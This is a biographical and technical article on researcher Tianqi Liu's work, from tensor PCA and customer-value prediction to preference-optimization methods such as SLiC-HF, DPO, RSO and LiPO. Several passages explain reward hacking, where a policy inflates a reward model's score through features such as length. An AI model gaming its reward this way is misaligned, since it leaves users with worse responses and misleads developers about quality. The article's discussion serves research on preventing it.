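# Tianqi Liu: from statistics and ranking research at Google to language-model alignment at Google DeepMind

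## Doctoral training and first years at Google, to 2022

Tianqi Liu is a statistician by training who works on language-model alignment, which means getting models to produce the responses people want. Bibliographic records list Liu at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Liu became known for methods that fit language models to human preferences, chiefly Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO, 2023) and Listwise Preference Optimization (LiPO, 2024), and for a method of training reward models to be harder to game (RRM, 2024).

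### Education and identity

Liu received a PhD in statistics from Yale University in 2017 under the biostatistician Hongyu Zhao, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Tianqi Liu* page. The dissertation was titled *Some Statistical Methods for Brain Gene Expression Data*, and its subtitle lists dimension reduction, feature screening and causal inference.

Several researchers publish under this name. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists the Liu at Google DeepMind as *Tianqi Liu 0002*, separate from one namesake at Sichuan University and another at Huazhong University of Science and Technology. The papers in that entry begin in 2021, so it does not connect the DeepMind researcher with Yale.

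An ORCID, a number that researchers register so that databases can tell them apart from others of the same name, links the Tianqi Liu at Yale to the one at Google DeepMind. *Characterizing Spatiotemporal Transcriptome of the Human Brain Via Low-Rank Tensor Decomposition* (Liu, Yuan and Zhao, 2022), published in the journal Statistics in Biosciences, gives Liu's address as Yale's Department of Biostatistics, and its title page carries a single ORCID, 0000-0003-4497-3317. The author database CSAuthors lists the same number on its page *Tianqi Liu*, with Google DeepMind as the affiliation. The work dates from Liu's doctorate, which explains the Yale address on an article published after Liu had been at Google for years. A preprint under almost the same title is dated February 27, 2017.

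No reliable source gives Liu's earlier degrees or the date they joined Google. Liu's Google Research staff page, *Tianqi Liu*, lists publications but has no biography. Liu's earliest known paper with a Google address, *A Deep Probabilistic Model for Customer Lifetime Value Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Miao, December 2019), gives Liu's affiliation as Google Research in New York. The staff page lists that paper with the later work on text and on LiPO, which indicates that the 2019 author and the DeepMind researcher are the same person.

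### Tensor principal component analysis

The preprint, by Liu, Yuan and Zhao (2017), fits the first topic of the dissertation. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way to shrink a large table of numbers, finds a few patterns whose combinations reproduce most of the table's variation. Each measurement of gene expression in the developing brain belongs to a gene, a brain region and a period of life, so the data form a three-way array rather than a table. The data came from a 2011 study by Kang and colleagues of 57 post-mortem brains, with ages from a few weeks after conception to 82 years. After selecting genes and regions, Liu, Yuan and Zhao had an array of 1,087 genes by 10 areas of the neocortex by 13 periods.

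To use ordinary PCA on such an array, analysts first pool one of the three dimensions away. If they average over time, they get regional patterns for a whole life at once. If they pool the regions, they get time courses that every region has to share. What disappears in both cases is a regional pattern that changes with age. Tensor PCA keeps the array whole and describes the expression of gene g in region s at time t as a short sum of products plus noise:

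x(g, s, t) = √G · Σₖ λₖ uₖ(g) vₖ(s) wₖ(t) + noise

Here G is the number of genes, vₖ is a pattern across regions, wₖ is the time course of that pattern, uₖ(g) measures how strongly gene g follows it, and λₖ is its size. The patterns within each of the three families are at right angles to one another, as in ordinary PCA, which keeps the problem well defined.

Finding the best sum of this kind is computationally intractable in general, so the method works in two steps.

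1. *Unfolding.* Lay the 10 × 13 combinations of region and period side by side, which turns the array into a table of 1,087 rows and 130 columns. An ordinary matrix decomposition (the singular value decomposition) then yields the leading patterns of length 130. Fold each one back into a 10 × 13 table and decompose it again to get a first estimate of v and w.
2. *Power iteration.* Multiply the array by the current v and w to get a new u, then by u and w to get a new v, then by u and v to get a new w. Rescale each to length one, subtract a small correction for noise from v and w, and repeat.

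Liu and colleagues proved that, for S regions and T periods, the error of unfolding alone shrinks in proportion to √(ST/G), and that iteration improves this to √((S + T)/G), the best rate any method can reach. Ignoring constants, the two expressions are about 0.35 and 0.15 for the dimensions of the brain data.

In simulations with moderate noise, gene clusters found with tensor PCA scored 0.66 on the adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement with the true clusters (1 is perfect), against 0.24 for ordinary PCA. The simulated data followed the tensor model, which favoured the method. The brain data are a fairer test, but they have no known right answer. Their first component was a gradient across the cortex between the inferior temporal and medial prefrontal areas. It weakened through fetal life and had almost vanished after early infancy, a change that a single average over all 13 periods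 could not have shown. Other groups had already reported such a gradient and the fading of regional differences, so the finding is more evidence for the method than new biology.

### A loss function for customer value

In the 2019 paper, Liu moved from genes to advertising, where a standard tool again handled the data badly. Customer lifetime value is what a customer will spend over a fixed period, such as one year. Wang and colleagues wanted to predict it for new customers right after their first purchase. Many of them never come back, so their value is zero, while a few of those who do return spend many times the typical amount. The usual training loss, squared error, pulls a model toward an average of these two groups, and a few very large values can make training unstable.

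They replaced it with a loss derived from a zero-inflated lognormal distribution. With probability 1 − p the customer spends nothing more. With probability p the customer spends an amount whose logarithm follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The last layer of a neural network outputs all three numbers for each customer, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood of what the customer then did:

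- for a customer who did not return: −log(1 − p)
- for a customer who spent x: −log p + log(xσ√(2π)) + (log x − μ)²/(2σ²)

One network learns both whether customers return and how much they spend, which earlier systems split between two models. The mean of the lognormal part is exp(μ + σ²/2), so the expected value of a customer is p·exp(μ + σ²/2). If p = 0.2, μ = 3 and σ = 1, a returning customer spends exp(3.5) ≈ 33.1 on average, and the expected value is 0.2 × 33.1 ≈ 6.6. The network has to estimate the spread as well as the centre, because leaving out the σ²/2 term would give 0.2 × exp(3) ≈ 4.0, which is about 40 per cent too low.

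If spending really is lognormal, the new loss is also more efficient, and its advantage grows as the tail gets heavier. The variance of a plain average is proportional to exp(σ²) − 1, while that of the lognormal estimate is proportional to σ² + σ⁴/2. These are 1.7 and 1.5 at σ = 1, but 53.6 and 12 at σ = 2.

On purchase records from twenty companies, the rank correlation between predicted and actual value was on average 48 per cent higher with the new loss than with squared error when both trained a neural network. Most of that gain came from the loss, since a linear model with the same loss did only about 2 per cent worse than the network. The result was much weaker on the second dataset, which covered donations to a veterans' charity. About 95 per cent of the people in it had donated nothing, and the rank correlation rose from 0.020 to 0.027, so both models ranked people little better than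 chance. The best network would have raised a profit of $15,498, compared with $14,712 for the winner of the original 1998 competition, but Wang and colleagues picked it from 50 training runs.

### News and text encoders

By 2021 Liu was working on text with Jialu Liu and Cong Yu of Google Research. They wrote three papers together, two of them also with Jiawei Han of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. All three papers concern encoders, neural networks that turn a text into a list of numbers (an embedding) that simpler programs can use to classify or compare texts. BERT, which Google published in 2018, was the usual starting point.

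News is difficult for such encoders because new names and events keep appearing, and people cannot label articles fast enough. *NewsEmbed* (Liu, Liu and Yu, 2021), to which Jialu Liu and Tianqi Liu contributed equally, used publication dates and publishers' own categories instead. Many outlets report the same event within a day, so two related articles dated at most one day apart probably tell the same story, while articles that look related but are dated at least a year apart probably do not. The encoder trains on triplets of an anchor article, a positive and a negative, and learns to place the anchor nearer to the positive. The date rule fails for subjects that come up every year, such as the minimum wage, so a small classifier removes those cases. The team took topic labels from the section pages and feeds that publishers use to sort their articles.

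The result was billions of training examples with little human labelling. On four news classification datasets, a simple classifier on top of the frozen embeddings averaged 84.2 per cent accuracy, against 82.8 for the next best encoder. However, the specialised training lowered the model's scores on all eight tasks of a general language benchmark.

The second paper dealt with an earlier stage, in which encoders learn from raw text. BERT learns by filling in masked words, which make up only about 15 per cent of the input. ELECTRA, a later design, uses two networks. A generator replaces some words with plausible substitutes, and a discriminator marks every word as original or replaced, so it learns from the whole input. But this yes-or-no task is often too easy. *Training ELECTRA Augmented with Multi-word Selection* (Shen et al., 2021), with Tianqi Liu as third author, added a harder one. At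 each altered position, the discriminator also has to pick the original word from six candidates, five of them drawn from the generator's own guesses. On SQuAD 2.0, which tests answering questions from a passage, the base-size model scored 84.51, 2.99 points above ELECTRA trained on the same data. For the large model, the lead was about one point.

The third paper also dealt with efficiency, this time in running a model after training. A news service may need many labels for each article, such as its topic and whether it is opinion. The best multi-task models of the time had to run the article through the network once for every label. In *All Birds with One Stone*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) found a way to produce all the labels in one pass. Liu shared first authorship with Jiaxin Huang and was the corresponding author.

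In their design, each task has two trainable vectors, and the model places the vectors of all tasks together in front of the text. To make a prediction for a task, the model passes the network's output at that task's two positions through a small layer used only for that task. Training on an example for one task leaves the other tasks' vectors unchanged, so a large task cannot disrupt the vectors of a small one. On eight news labelling tasks, the model averaged 88.4 per cent accuracy in a single pass, against 87.0 for eight separate models. The closest competing method came within 0.3 points but needed eight passes, so the saving in computation matters more than the gain in accuracy.

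### Concepts behind the later work

From 2023, Liu worked mainly on models that write text. Such a model is a *policy*, which assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. After a first round of training on raw text, developers usually apply *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The resulting model is the SFT policy. Imitation is limited because an example shows one acceptable response, but not which of two acceptable responses is better.

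A *preference pair* supplies that information, with two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Good human labels are slow and expensive to collect, according to an abstract on the Google Research page, so developers often use a strong language model to label the pairs, which may add noise. A *reward model* learns from many such pairs to score responses. The most common form gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The probability that the first response beats the second is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the first score minus the second. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88.

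*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) then trains the policy against these scores. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of those that score well. The quantity to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT)

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the policy matches the SFT policy and grows as the two move apart. The constant β sets the price of moving. With β = 0.1, a policy with an average reward of 1.5 at a divergence of 4 is worth 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1. Another with a higher reward of 1.8 at a divergence of 10 is worth only 0.8, so training would prefer the first. Liu's best-known methods belong to a family, with DPO and SLiC-HF among its first members, that pursues the same end without reinforcement learning. The divergence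 term is there because a reward model is only an estimate of what people want, and a policy that strays far from the SFT policy can fall into *reward hacking*, gaining a high score through features such as length that do not make a response better.

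## Learning from human preferences without reinforcement learning, 2023

The reinforcement-learning step of RLHF needed a lot of computing resources and was hard to get right. Developers usually ran it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which needs four networks: the policy, the reward model, a frozen copy of the SFT policy for measuring how far the policy has moved from it, and a value network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. In the system that Stiennon and colleagues built in 2020 to summarise Reddit posts, all four were the same size, so their weights took four times the memory of the policy alone. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *SLiC-HF* that PPO is also slow, because the policy has to generate new responses during training and each batch has to wait for the previous update to finish.

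Training could also become unstable. Some prompts earn high rewards whatever the response. This baseline doesn't affect which response is best, but it makes the updates noisy unless the algorithm subtracts it. The value network can estimate the baseline, but it can also be difficult to train, according to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). Both groups published in May 2023, and both replaced reinforcement learning with a loss that a developer can minimise much as in supervised fine-tuning.

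### SLiC-HF

Liu was the third author of the paper on SLiC-HF (Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback), after Yao Zhao and Rishabh Joshi. For a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

max(0, δ − log π(y⁺|x) + log π(y⁻|x)) − λ log π(y_ref|x)

The max(…) term is a hinge loss with margin δ. With δ = 1, it is zero once the policy makes the preferred response at least e ≈ 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. It is 1 if the two are equally probable, and 2 if the rejected response is e times as probable as the preferred one. The last term rewards the policy for keeping a reference response y_ref probable, which holds the policy near the SFT policy without keeping a frozen copy of the SFT policy in memory.

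Zhao and colleagues tried two sources of preference pairs. The direct version used human preference pairs that other researchers had already collected on responses from other models. In the sample-and-rank version, the SFT policy generated eight responses to each prompt, and a ranking model compared them in a knockout tournament, with each match supplying one pair. The direct version needs no extra model, but its summaries kept getting longer throughout training, while sample-and-rank converged reliably.

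They tested both versions of SLiC-HF, direct and sample-and-rank, on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of forum posts with short summaries, using a T5 model of 770 million parameters. The ranking model ranked the SFT policy's summaries above the human-written references 45.0 per cent of the time. This rose to 65.4 per cent with more fine-tuning on the best of eight samples, 82.9 per cent with the direct version and 86.2 per cent with sample-and-rank. The comparison favours sample-and-rank, because the same model had ranked its training pairs. But human raters, who compared four summaries for each of 100 posts, also chose the SLiC-HF summary as the best 73 per cent of the time.

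The main comparison was with the 6-billion-parameter PPO model of Stiennon and colleagues. Raters preferred SLiC-HF by 66 to 34 per cent, although its policy was about an eighth of the size. Its summaries were longer, at 36.9 words against 33.0, and the two systems were about equal once Zhao and colleagues controlled for length. The team used summaries the older system had already produced, and their ranking model had 11 billion parameters against 6 billion for the older reward model. The experiment therefore supports the claim that simpler training can produce similar quality, but it does not isolate the effect of the loss.

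### DPO as logistic regression

Rafailov and colleagues, at Stanford University, derived their loss from the RLHF objective itself. For any reward r, the policy that best trades reward against divergence from the SFT policy has an exact form:

π\*(y|x) = π_SFT(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy π\* multiplies the SFT policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, which makes it impractical to compute. Solving the equation for the reward gives

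r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels, leaving a loss with no reward model in it:

−log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x)/π_SFT(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π_SFT(y⁻|x)) )

where σ is the function, given earlier, that turns a difference in reward into a probability. The whole expression is the loss of logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. The outcome is which response the rater preferred. The log-odds are β times the difference between two changes since the SFT policy, one in the log-probability of the preferred response and one in that of the rejected response.

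At the start of training the policy equals the SFT policy, so the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If β = 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the log-odds become 0.1 × (0.693 + 0.693) ≈ 0.139. The predicted probability then rises to 0.535 and the loss falls to 0.626. Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly have the largest effect on the next update. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

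On Reddit TL;DR, DPO's summaries beat the human-written references about 61 per cent of the time, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4, compared with 57 per cent for PPO at its best setting. Human raters who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO 58 per cent of the time.

### The source of the pairs

In September 2023, Liu, Zhao and colleagues argued in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* that preference pairs should ideally consist of responses sampled from the optimal policy, π\*, because training uses the pairs to estimate that policy. DPO's loss can use responses from any model, and DPO had learned from responses by other policies. SLiC-HF had sampled from the SFT policy. Sampling directly from π\* is impossible because it is the policy that training is meant to find, so their method, Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO), samples from an estimate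 of it.

Liu and colleagues present this as a requirement of maximum likelihood estimation, but the mathematics does not support so strong a claim. Logistic regression does not need its inputs to come from a particular distribution, and they acknowledge that the preference equation holds for any pair of responses. The better, practical reason is that with limited data and an imperfect model, a policy learns most about the kinds of response it has seen, so comparisons between two poor responses do little to help it choose between two good ones.

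RSO works as follows:

1. *Train a reward model on human preference pairs.* It reads a prompt with two responses, A and B, and outputs the probability that A is better.
2. *Sample 64 responses to each prompt from the SFT policy.*
3. *Score each response.* The reward model compares it with one baseline response, also from the SFT policy, and the log-odds of winning become its reward.
4. *Keep eight of the 64 by rejection sampling.*
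5. *Form four pairs from the eight* and let the reward model label the better response in each.
6. *Train the policy on these pairs* with DPO's logistic loss or a hinge loss.

Rejection sampling is an old statistical technique for drawing from a distribution that is hard to sample. One draws from an easier distribution and keeps each draw with a probability proportional to the ratio of the two. Here the easier distribution is the SFT policy, and the ratio follows from the formula for π\*:

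π\*(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x)

To turn the ratio into a probability, divide it by its largest possible value, exp(r_max/β)/Z(x), where r_max is the highest reward of any response. Z(x) cancels once more:

probability of keeping y = exp((r(x, y) − r_max)/β)

For three responses with rewards of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5, the probabilities in the first pass are:

| Reward | β = 0.05 | β = 0.5 | β = 5 |
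|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.00005 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | almost 0 | 0.05 | 0.74 |

In practice, r_max is the highest reward among the sampled candidates. After each pass, the algorithm removes the responses it has kept and finds the new maximum. If a first pass at β = 0.5 kept only the response with a reward of 2.0, the second would keep the one at 1.5 for certain and the one at 0.5 with probability exp(−2) ≈ 0.14. Every pass keeps at least one response, so the algorithm always collects eight. These responses only approximate samples from π\*, because the proof that the samples follow π\* assumes an unlimited number of candidates.

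The constant β controls how strongly the reward model affects which responses RSO keeps. When β is very large, RSO accepts every response and so samples from the SFT policy, much as SLiC-HF does. As β approaches zero, RSO keeps only the highest-scoring responses. This is best-of-N selection, which the developers of Anthropic's early assistant and of Meta's Llama 2 had called rejection sampling. Liu and colleagues connect best-of-N with reward hacking because it selects responses by reward score alone. If the reward model overrates long responses, for instance, best-of-N will pick overlong ones for every prompt, while a moderate β also lets through some that score lower. They tested β values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and got the best win rate on Reddit TL;DR at 0.5.

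The loss uses a constant, γ, where DPO uses β. Liu and colleagues set γ separately from β and found that 0.05 worked best. The two constants are equal in the derivation, but a loss with γ = 0.05 trains toward a policy that follows the reward model much more closely than the policy the pairs came from. The version of RSO they ran was therefore based on theory but adjusted by tuning, and the evidence for it is mainly experimental.

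Their framework also related SLiC-HF to DPO by treating DPO as logistic regression and SLiC-HF as nearly a support vector machine, a classifier that uses a hinge loss to separate two classes by a margin. SLiC-HF's hinge loss compares the policy's raw probabilities, whereas DPO divides each by the SFT policy's probability. Liu and colleagues added this division to the hinge loss, and the modified loss performed about as well as DPO's.

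### Experiments with RSO

The experiments used Reddit TL;DR and the helpfulness part of AnthropicHH, a dataset of conversations between people and an AI assistant. The policy was T5-large (770 million parameters) and the reward model was T5-XXL (11 billion). A policy can learn to exploit the reward model that labels its training data, so Liu and colleagues also evaluated responses with AutoSxS, in which Google's PaLM 2-L language model compares two responses after seeing a few worked examples. PaLM 2-L judges each pair eight times, four of them with the order reversed. The table gives AutoSxS win rates against the datasets' reference responses, all with the logistic loss, and includes a second experiment in which the policy was also a T5-XXL.

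| Source of pairs | TL;DR, T5-large | AnthropicHH, T5-large | TL;DR, T5-XXL | AnthropicHH, T5-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference data (DPO) | 67.72 | 24.01 | 85.03 | 52.80 |
| SFT policy, labelled by reward model | 69.02 | 39.56 | 85.66 | 66.79 |
| Rejection sampling (RSO) | 71.86 | 40.98 | 86.01 | 70.26 |

RSO scored highest in every column, but rejection sampling, the method it is named after, was not always the main reason. With the T5-large policy on AnthropicHH, RSO beat DPO by 17.0 points. Using fresh responses from the SFT policy, labeled by the reward model, accounts for 15.6 of these points, and rejection sampling for only 1.4. A 1.4-point difference may be partly noise, since Liu and colleagues report AutoSxS scores of both 69.02 and 68.51 for what seems to be the same TL;DR setting. On TL;DR, rejection sampling contributed more, adding 2.8 points of RSO's 4.1-point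 lead over DPO. With the larger policy, the pattern reversed: rejection sampling added 3.5 points on AnthropicHH but only 0.35 on TL;DR.

Human raters gave rejection sampling stronger support. They saw one response from each method and chose the best. On TL;DR they picked RSO 48 per cent of the time, DPO 21 per cent and the policy trained on SFT samples 10 per cent. On AnthropicHH the shares were 31, 15 and 22 per cent. The TL;DR raters preferred DPO to the policy trained on SFT samples, while AutoSxS ranked them the other way round, so the small differences in the table may not reflect what people prefer.

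Liu and colleagues also checked whether RSO gained only from having 64 candidates to choose from. When they ran a full tournament among all 64 SFT samples, the AutoSxS win rate on TL;DR was 71.08%, less than a percentage point below RSO, but the tournament produced 63 training pairs per prompt, compared with RSO's four. RAFT, an earlier method that imitates only the best sample, reached 53.77%, which suggests that training needs the rejected responses too.

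One result bears directly on reward hacking. On TL;DR with RSO's pairs, SLiC-HF's original hinge loss had a higher win rate than the logistic loss according to the training reward model (93.36% against 92.37%), but a lower AutoSxS win rate (69.26% against 71.86%). With human preference pairs, the AutoSxS gap was larger (60.54% against 67.72%). Liu and colleagues had also trained a separate "gold" reward model as a check, and the hinge loss scored higher on that model too in both cases. The gold model was trained on the same human preferences as the first, so it may have had the same flaws. Liu's later work on robust reward models addressed this problem in the reward models themselves.

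The paper does not compare RSO with reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues explain that they "lack expertise on RLHF" and rely on DPO's earlier results to show that methods of this kind are competitive. They compare RSO with DPO and SLiC-HF instead, and find that it improves on both for policies of up to 11 billion parameters. They say the extra sampling and ranking takes under 10 per cent of total training time. RSO still needs a reward model, which DPO had made unnecessary.

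### Later use

DPO became the standard method of the three. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) has a section on it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) lists Llama 3 Instruct and Nvidia's Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant. Lambert calls SLiC-HF the first modern algorithm of its kind but says it "did not catch on", for reasons that are hard to untangle. Lambert cites RSO in the chapter on rejection sampling, as a principled account of how that technique relates to other ways of learning from preferences.

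Open-source libraries associate RSO with its hinge loss, which is less distinctive than its rejection sampling. TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library, has a "hinge" option that the company's *DPO Trainer* page credits to RSO and SLiC-HF, with DPO's logistic loss as the default. The torchtune library has a function called RSOLoss, which PyTorch's *torchtune.rlhf.loss.RSOLoss* page identifies as the same hinge loss, based on TRL's code. In Liu's experiments, the hinge loss performed about as well as DPO's, and the gains came from rejection sampling, which neither option includes.

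The question behind RSO, which model should write the responses in preference data, outlasted the algorithm. Later variants such as Online DPO generate new responses from the current policy during training, so they don't need to estimate in advance what a better policy would write. The developers of Tülu 3, a 2024 open model, found that preference data should include responses from the model in training. By 2025 there was also evidence that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than which model wrote them. The developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 paired responses from a strong model with responses from a weak one. Lambert considers the choice of algorithm much less important than the data and the starting model.

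Reinforcement learning has since become the leading approach again. Several studies that Lambert cites found that it slightly outperforms DPO and its variants, although developers still use DPO because it is simple and quick to experiment with. The larger change came with reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 (2025), which learn mainly from rewards that a program can verify, such as a reward for a correct mathematical answer. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* for TRL now opens with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. GRPO scores several responses to a prompt against one another, so it needs no value network and avoids part of the computing burden that had made PPO unattractive in 2023. Verifiable rewards are also harder to exploit than a reward model's scores, and many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty for moving away from the starting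 policy.

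## Ranking methods and the move to Google DeepMind, 2023 to 2025

RSO keeps eight responses to each prompt but trains on them as four separate pairs. Search engines rank whole lists of web pages, and by 2023 researchers had spent about two decades developing ways to train models for that task. Liu began publishing with some of these researchers at Google that year. In February 2024 they applied ranking methods to alignment in Listwise Preference Optimization (LiPO).

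### Learning to rank

Learning to rank starts from a query, a set of documents and a label for each document that says how relevant it is. The model gives every document a score, and the search engine sorts by score. There are three families of training loss:

- *Pointwise* losses compare each document's score with its own label, for example by squared error. The model spends effort on exact values even where they make no difference to the order.
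- *Pairwise* losses take two documents with different labels and penalise the model unless the more relevant one scores clearly higher. RankSVM (2002) does this with a hinge loss and RankNet (2005) with a logistic loss.
- *Listwise* losses depend on all the documents for a query together. ListMLE, for instance, raises the probability of the complete correct order.

People mostly look at the first few results, so the usual measures of search quality give more weight to the top of the list. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) sums (2^label − 1)/log(1 + position) over the documents. Normalized DCG (NDCG) divides that sum by the best possible one, and NDCG@10 counts only the first ten positions. These measures don't work directly as training losses because a small change in a document's score usually leaves the order unchanged, so the measure stays flat until two documents swap places and then jumps.

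LambdaRank, which Microsoft researchers published in 2006, works around this by keeping the pairwise logistic loss and weighting each pair by how much DCG would change if the two documents swapped places. In 2018 Xuanhui Wang and four colleagues at Google justified the technique theoretically with a framework they named LambdaLoss.

### TF-Ranking and Liu's route into ranking

Google released TF-Ranking, an open-source library of ranking losses and measures for its TensorFlow software, in December 2018. Google used the library for search in Gmail and for suggesting files in Google Drive. The Google Research team that developed it included Wang, Michael Bendersky and Marc Najork. In 2022 they published Rax, a similar library for Google's newer JAX software, with Zhen Qin and others.

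LiPO relies heavily on this work, but Liu's publications do not indicate that Liu came from the TF-Ranking team. Liu's papers in dblp up to 2022 are about news and text encoders. The first one with Bendersky and Najork dates from May 2023 and is about distillation, the training of a small model to imitate a large one. Liu's first ranking paper followed in June 2023, with Qin as first author. By the end of 2024 Liu had written ten papers with Qin, three of which also had Wang as an author.

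The documents suggest that Liu came to ranking through co-authors who already worked on it, rather than through an internal posting. LiPO's code also fits this account better, since it takes its ranking losses from Rax. An internal posting that left no publications remains possible, because Liu's Google Research page names no team.

### Pairwise Ranking Prompting

*Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (June 2023) is about ranking documents with a language model not trained for the task. Earlier prompts were either pointwise, asking about one document at a time, or listwise, asking the model to order the whole list. Qin, Liu and their co-authors argued that ordinary language models do not fully understand either kind of prompt. Pointwise prompts require scores that are comparable across separate calls, and listwise prompts require a complete and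 consistent ordering in one answer.

Pairwise Ranking Prompting (PRP) gives the model a much simpler task, which is to pick the more relevant of two passages for a query. Models can be biased towards whichever passage comes first, so PRP repeats each comparison with the order reversed and counts a tie if the answers conflict. The simplest version compares every pair and ranks documents by their wins. For 100 documents, that means 4,950 pairs and 9,900 calls to the model. Another version needs fewer calls because it works up the list from the bottom, comparing neighbours and swapping those in the wrong order. One pass moves the best document to the top, and ten passes determine the top ten with fewer than 1,000 comparisons.

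On two standard test sets, TREC-DL 2019 and 2020, PRP with the open 20-billion-parameter model Flan-UL2 performed about as well as the best earlier method, which used GPT-4, a model the team estimated to be 50 times larger. It beat InstructGPT, which has 175 billion parameters, by more than 10 per cent on every measure. On seven tasks from the BEIR benchmark, its average NDCG@10 was 4.2 per cent higher than that of a ChatGPT-based ranker.

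The same preference for comparisons over absolute scores had shaped the reward models in SLiC-HF and RSO, and the group found other uses for it. *LAMPO* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied it to classification with ordered classes, such as ratings in film reviews. The model compares a new text with each labelled example separately, and the method combines the answers into a class. In *PLaD* (2024), Zhang, Shen, Liu and colleagues used comparisons for distillation. They assumed that a large teacher model's response is always better than the small student's, which gave them preference pairs without labelling. They then trained the student on these pairs with SLiC-HF's hinge loss. On AnthropicHH the student's win rate reached 27.74 per cent, slightly above the teacher's 26.96.

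### From pairs to lists: LiPO

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *LiPO*, treated the prompt as the query and the responses as the documents. Liu and Qin contributed equally as first authors, and the final version appeared in the proceedings of NAACL, a computational-linguistics conference, in April 2025. Each response yᵢ has a label ψᵢ between 0 and 1 for its quality, and the policy gives it a score:

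sᵢ = β log(π(yᵢ|x)/π_ref(yᵢ|x))

This score is DPO's implicit reward, where π_ref is the SFT policy. It is positive if training has made the response more probable. Training should order the scores the same way as the labels, and any learning-to-rank loss can do this.

Several existing alignment methods are ranking losses under other names. The pairwise logistic loss is the sum of log(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))) over all pairs in which ψᵢ is greater than ψⱼ. With two responses there is only one such pair, and the loss is the same as DPO's. Replacing the logistic term with max(0, 1 − (sᵢ − sⱼ)) gives the hinge loss that the RSO paper adapted from SLiC-HF. Other researchers had developed a version of DPO for ranked lists, called PRO, and its loss is ListMLE.

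These losses use the labels only to decide which response is better. A pair labelled 0.9 and 0.1 counts the same as one labelled 0.51 and 0.49, although the second ordering could easily be a mistake. The reward model that supplied the labels agreed with human raters on only 73 per cent of held-out summary pairs and 70 per cent of assistant pairs. A list of eight responses contains 28 pairs, and many of them probably have nearly equal labels.

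The version that Liu and Qin's team recommends, LiPO-λ, multiplies the logistic loss for each pair by LambdaRank's weight:

Δᵢⱼ = |Gᵢ − Gⱼ| · |1/D(τ(i)) − 1/D(τ(j))|

The gain is Gᵢ = 2^ψᵢ − 1, and the discount is D(τ(i)) = log(1 + τ(i)), where τ(i) is the response's position when the list is sorted by the policy's current scores. Suppose that three responses have labels of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and that the policy already ranks them in that order. With natural logarithms the weights are:

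| Pair | Difference in gain | Difference in 1/D | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.452 | 0.532 | 0.24 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.794 | 0.721 | 0.57 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.342 | 0.189 | 0.06 |

The pair with the best and worst responses gets the most weight, about nine times as much as the pair with the second and third. Weight depends on position as well as quality, so pair 1–2 gets almost four times the weight of pair 2–3, even though the labels in each pair are equally far apart. The weights also change during training. If the policy ranked the three responses in reverse, the weight of pair 2–3 would rise to 0.18, because the worst response would now be in first place, and the weight of pair 1–2 would fall to 0.09.

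In search, this emphasis on the top reflects how people read a page of results. That reason does not directly apply to chatbots, whose users normally see one response instead of a list. One argument for the weights is that the policy has promoted the highest-scoring responses most, and errors among them are the most likely to reach a user, but the support for the weights is mainly experimental.

### How much the list helped

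The main experiments used a T5-large policy and the same two datasets as RSO, with a list of eight responses to each prompt. Liu and colleagues trained the pairwise methods on all the pairs from the same lists, so the comparison isolates the effect of the loss. The table gives percentage win rates from AutoSxS, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Loss | TL;DR | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise squared error | 39.94 ± 1.22 | 21.97 ± 0.85 |
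| Listwise softmax | 58.60 ± 1.22 | 28.87 ± 0.95 |
| Pairwise hinge (SLiC) | 67.16 ± 1.15 | 42.07 ± 1.01 |
| Pairwise logistic (DPO) | 67.09 ± 1.17 | 44.80 ± 1.00 |
| ListMLE (PRO) | 67.13 ± 1.08 | 43.25 ± 1.02 |
| LiPO-λ | 68.26 ± 1.05 | 47.90 ± 0.98 |

On AnthropicHH, LiPO-λ beat DPO by 3.1 points, and the intervals were well apart. On TL;DR the lead was 1.2 points and the intervals overlapped, so the difference could be due to chance. ListMLE did no better than DPO and softmax did much worse, so using a listwise loss was not enough to improve on DPO. Softmax suits data such as clicks, where most labels are zero, but here every response has a plausible label.

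Two further tests suggest that the improvement came from the weights. When the team held either the gain or the discount part of the weight constant, results on both datasets were worse than with the full weight. They also varied the number of responses on TL;DR, and only LiPO-λ reliably improved as the lists got longer.
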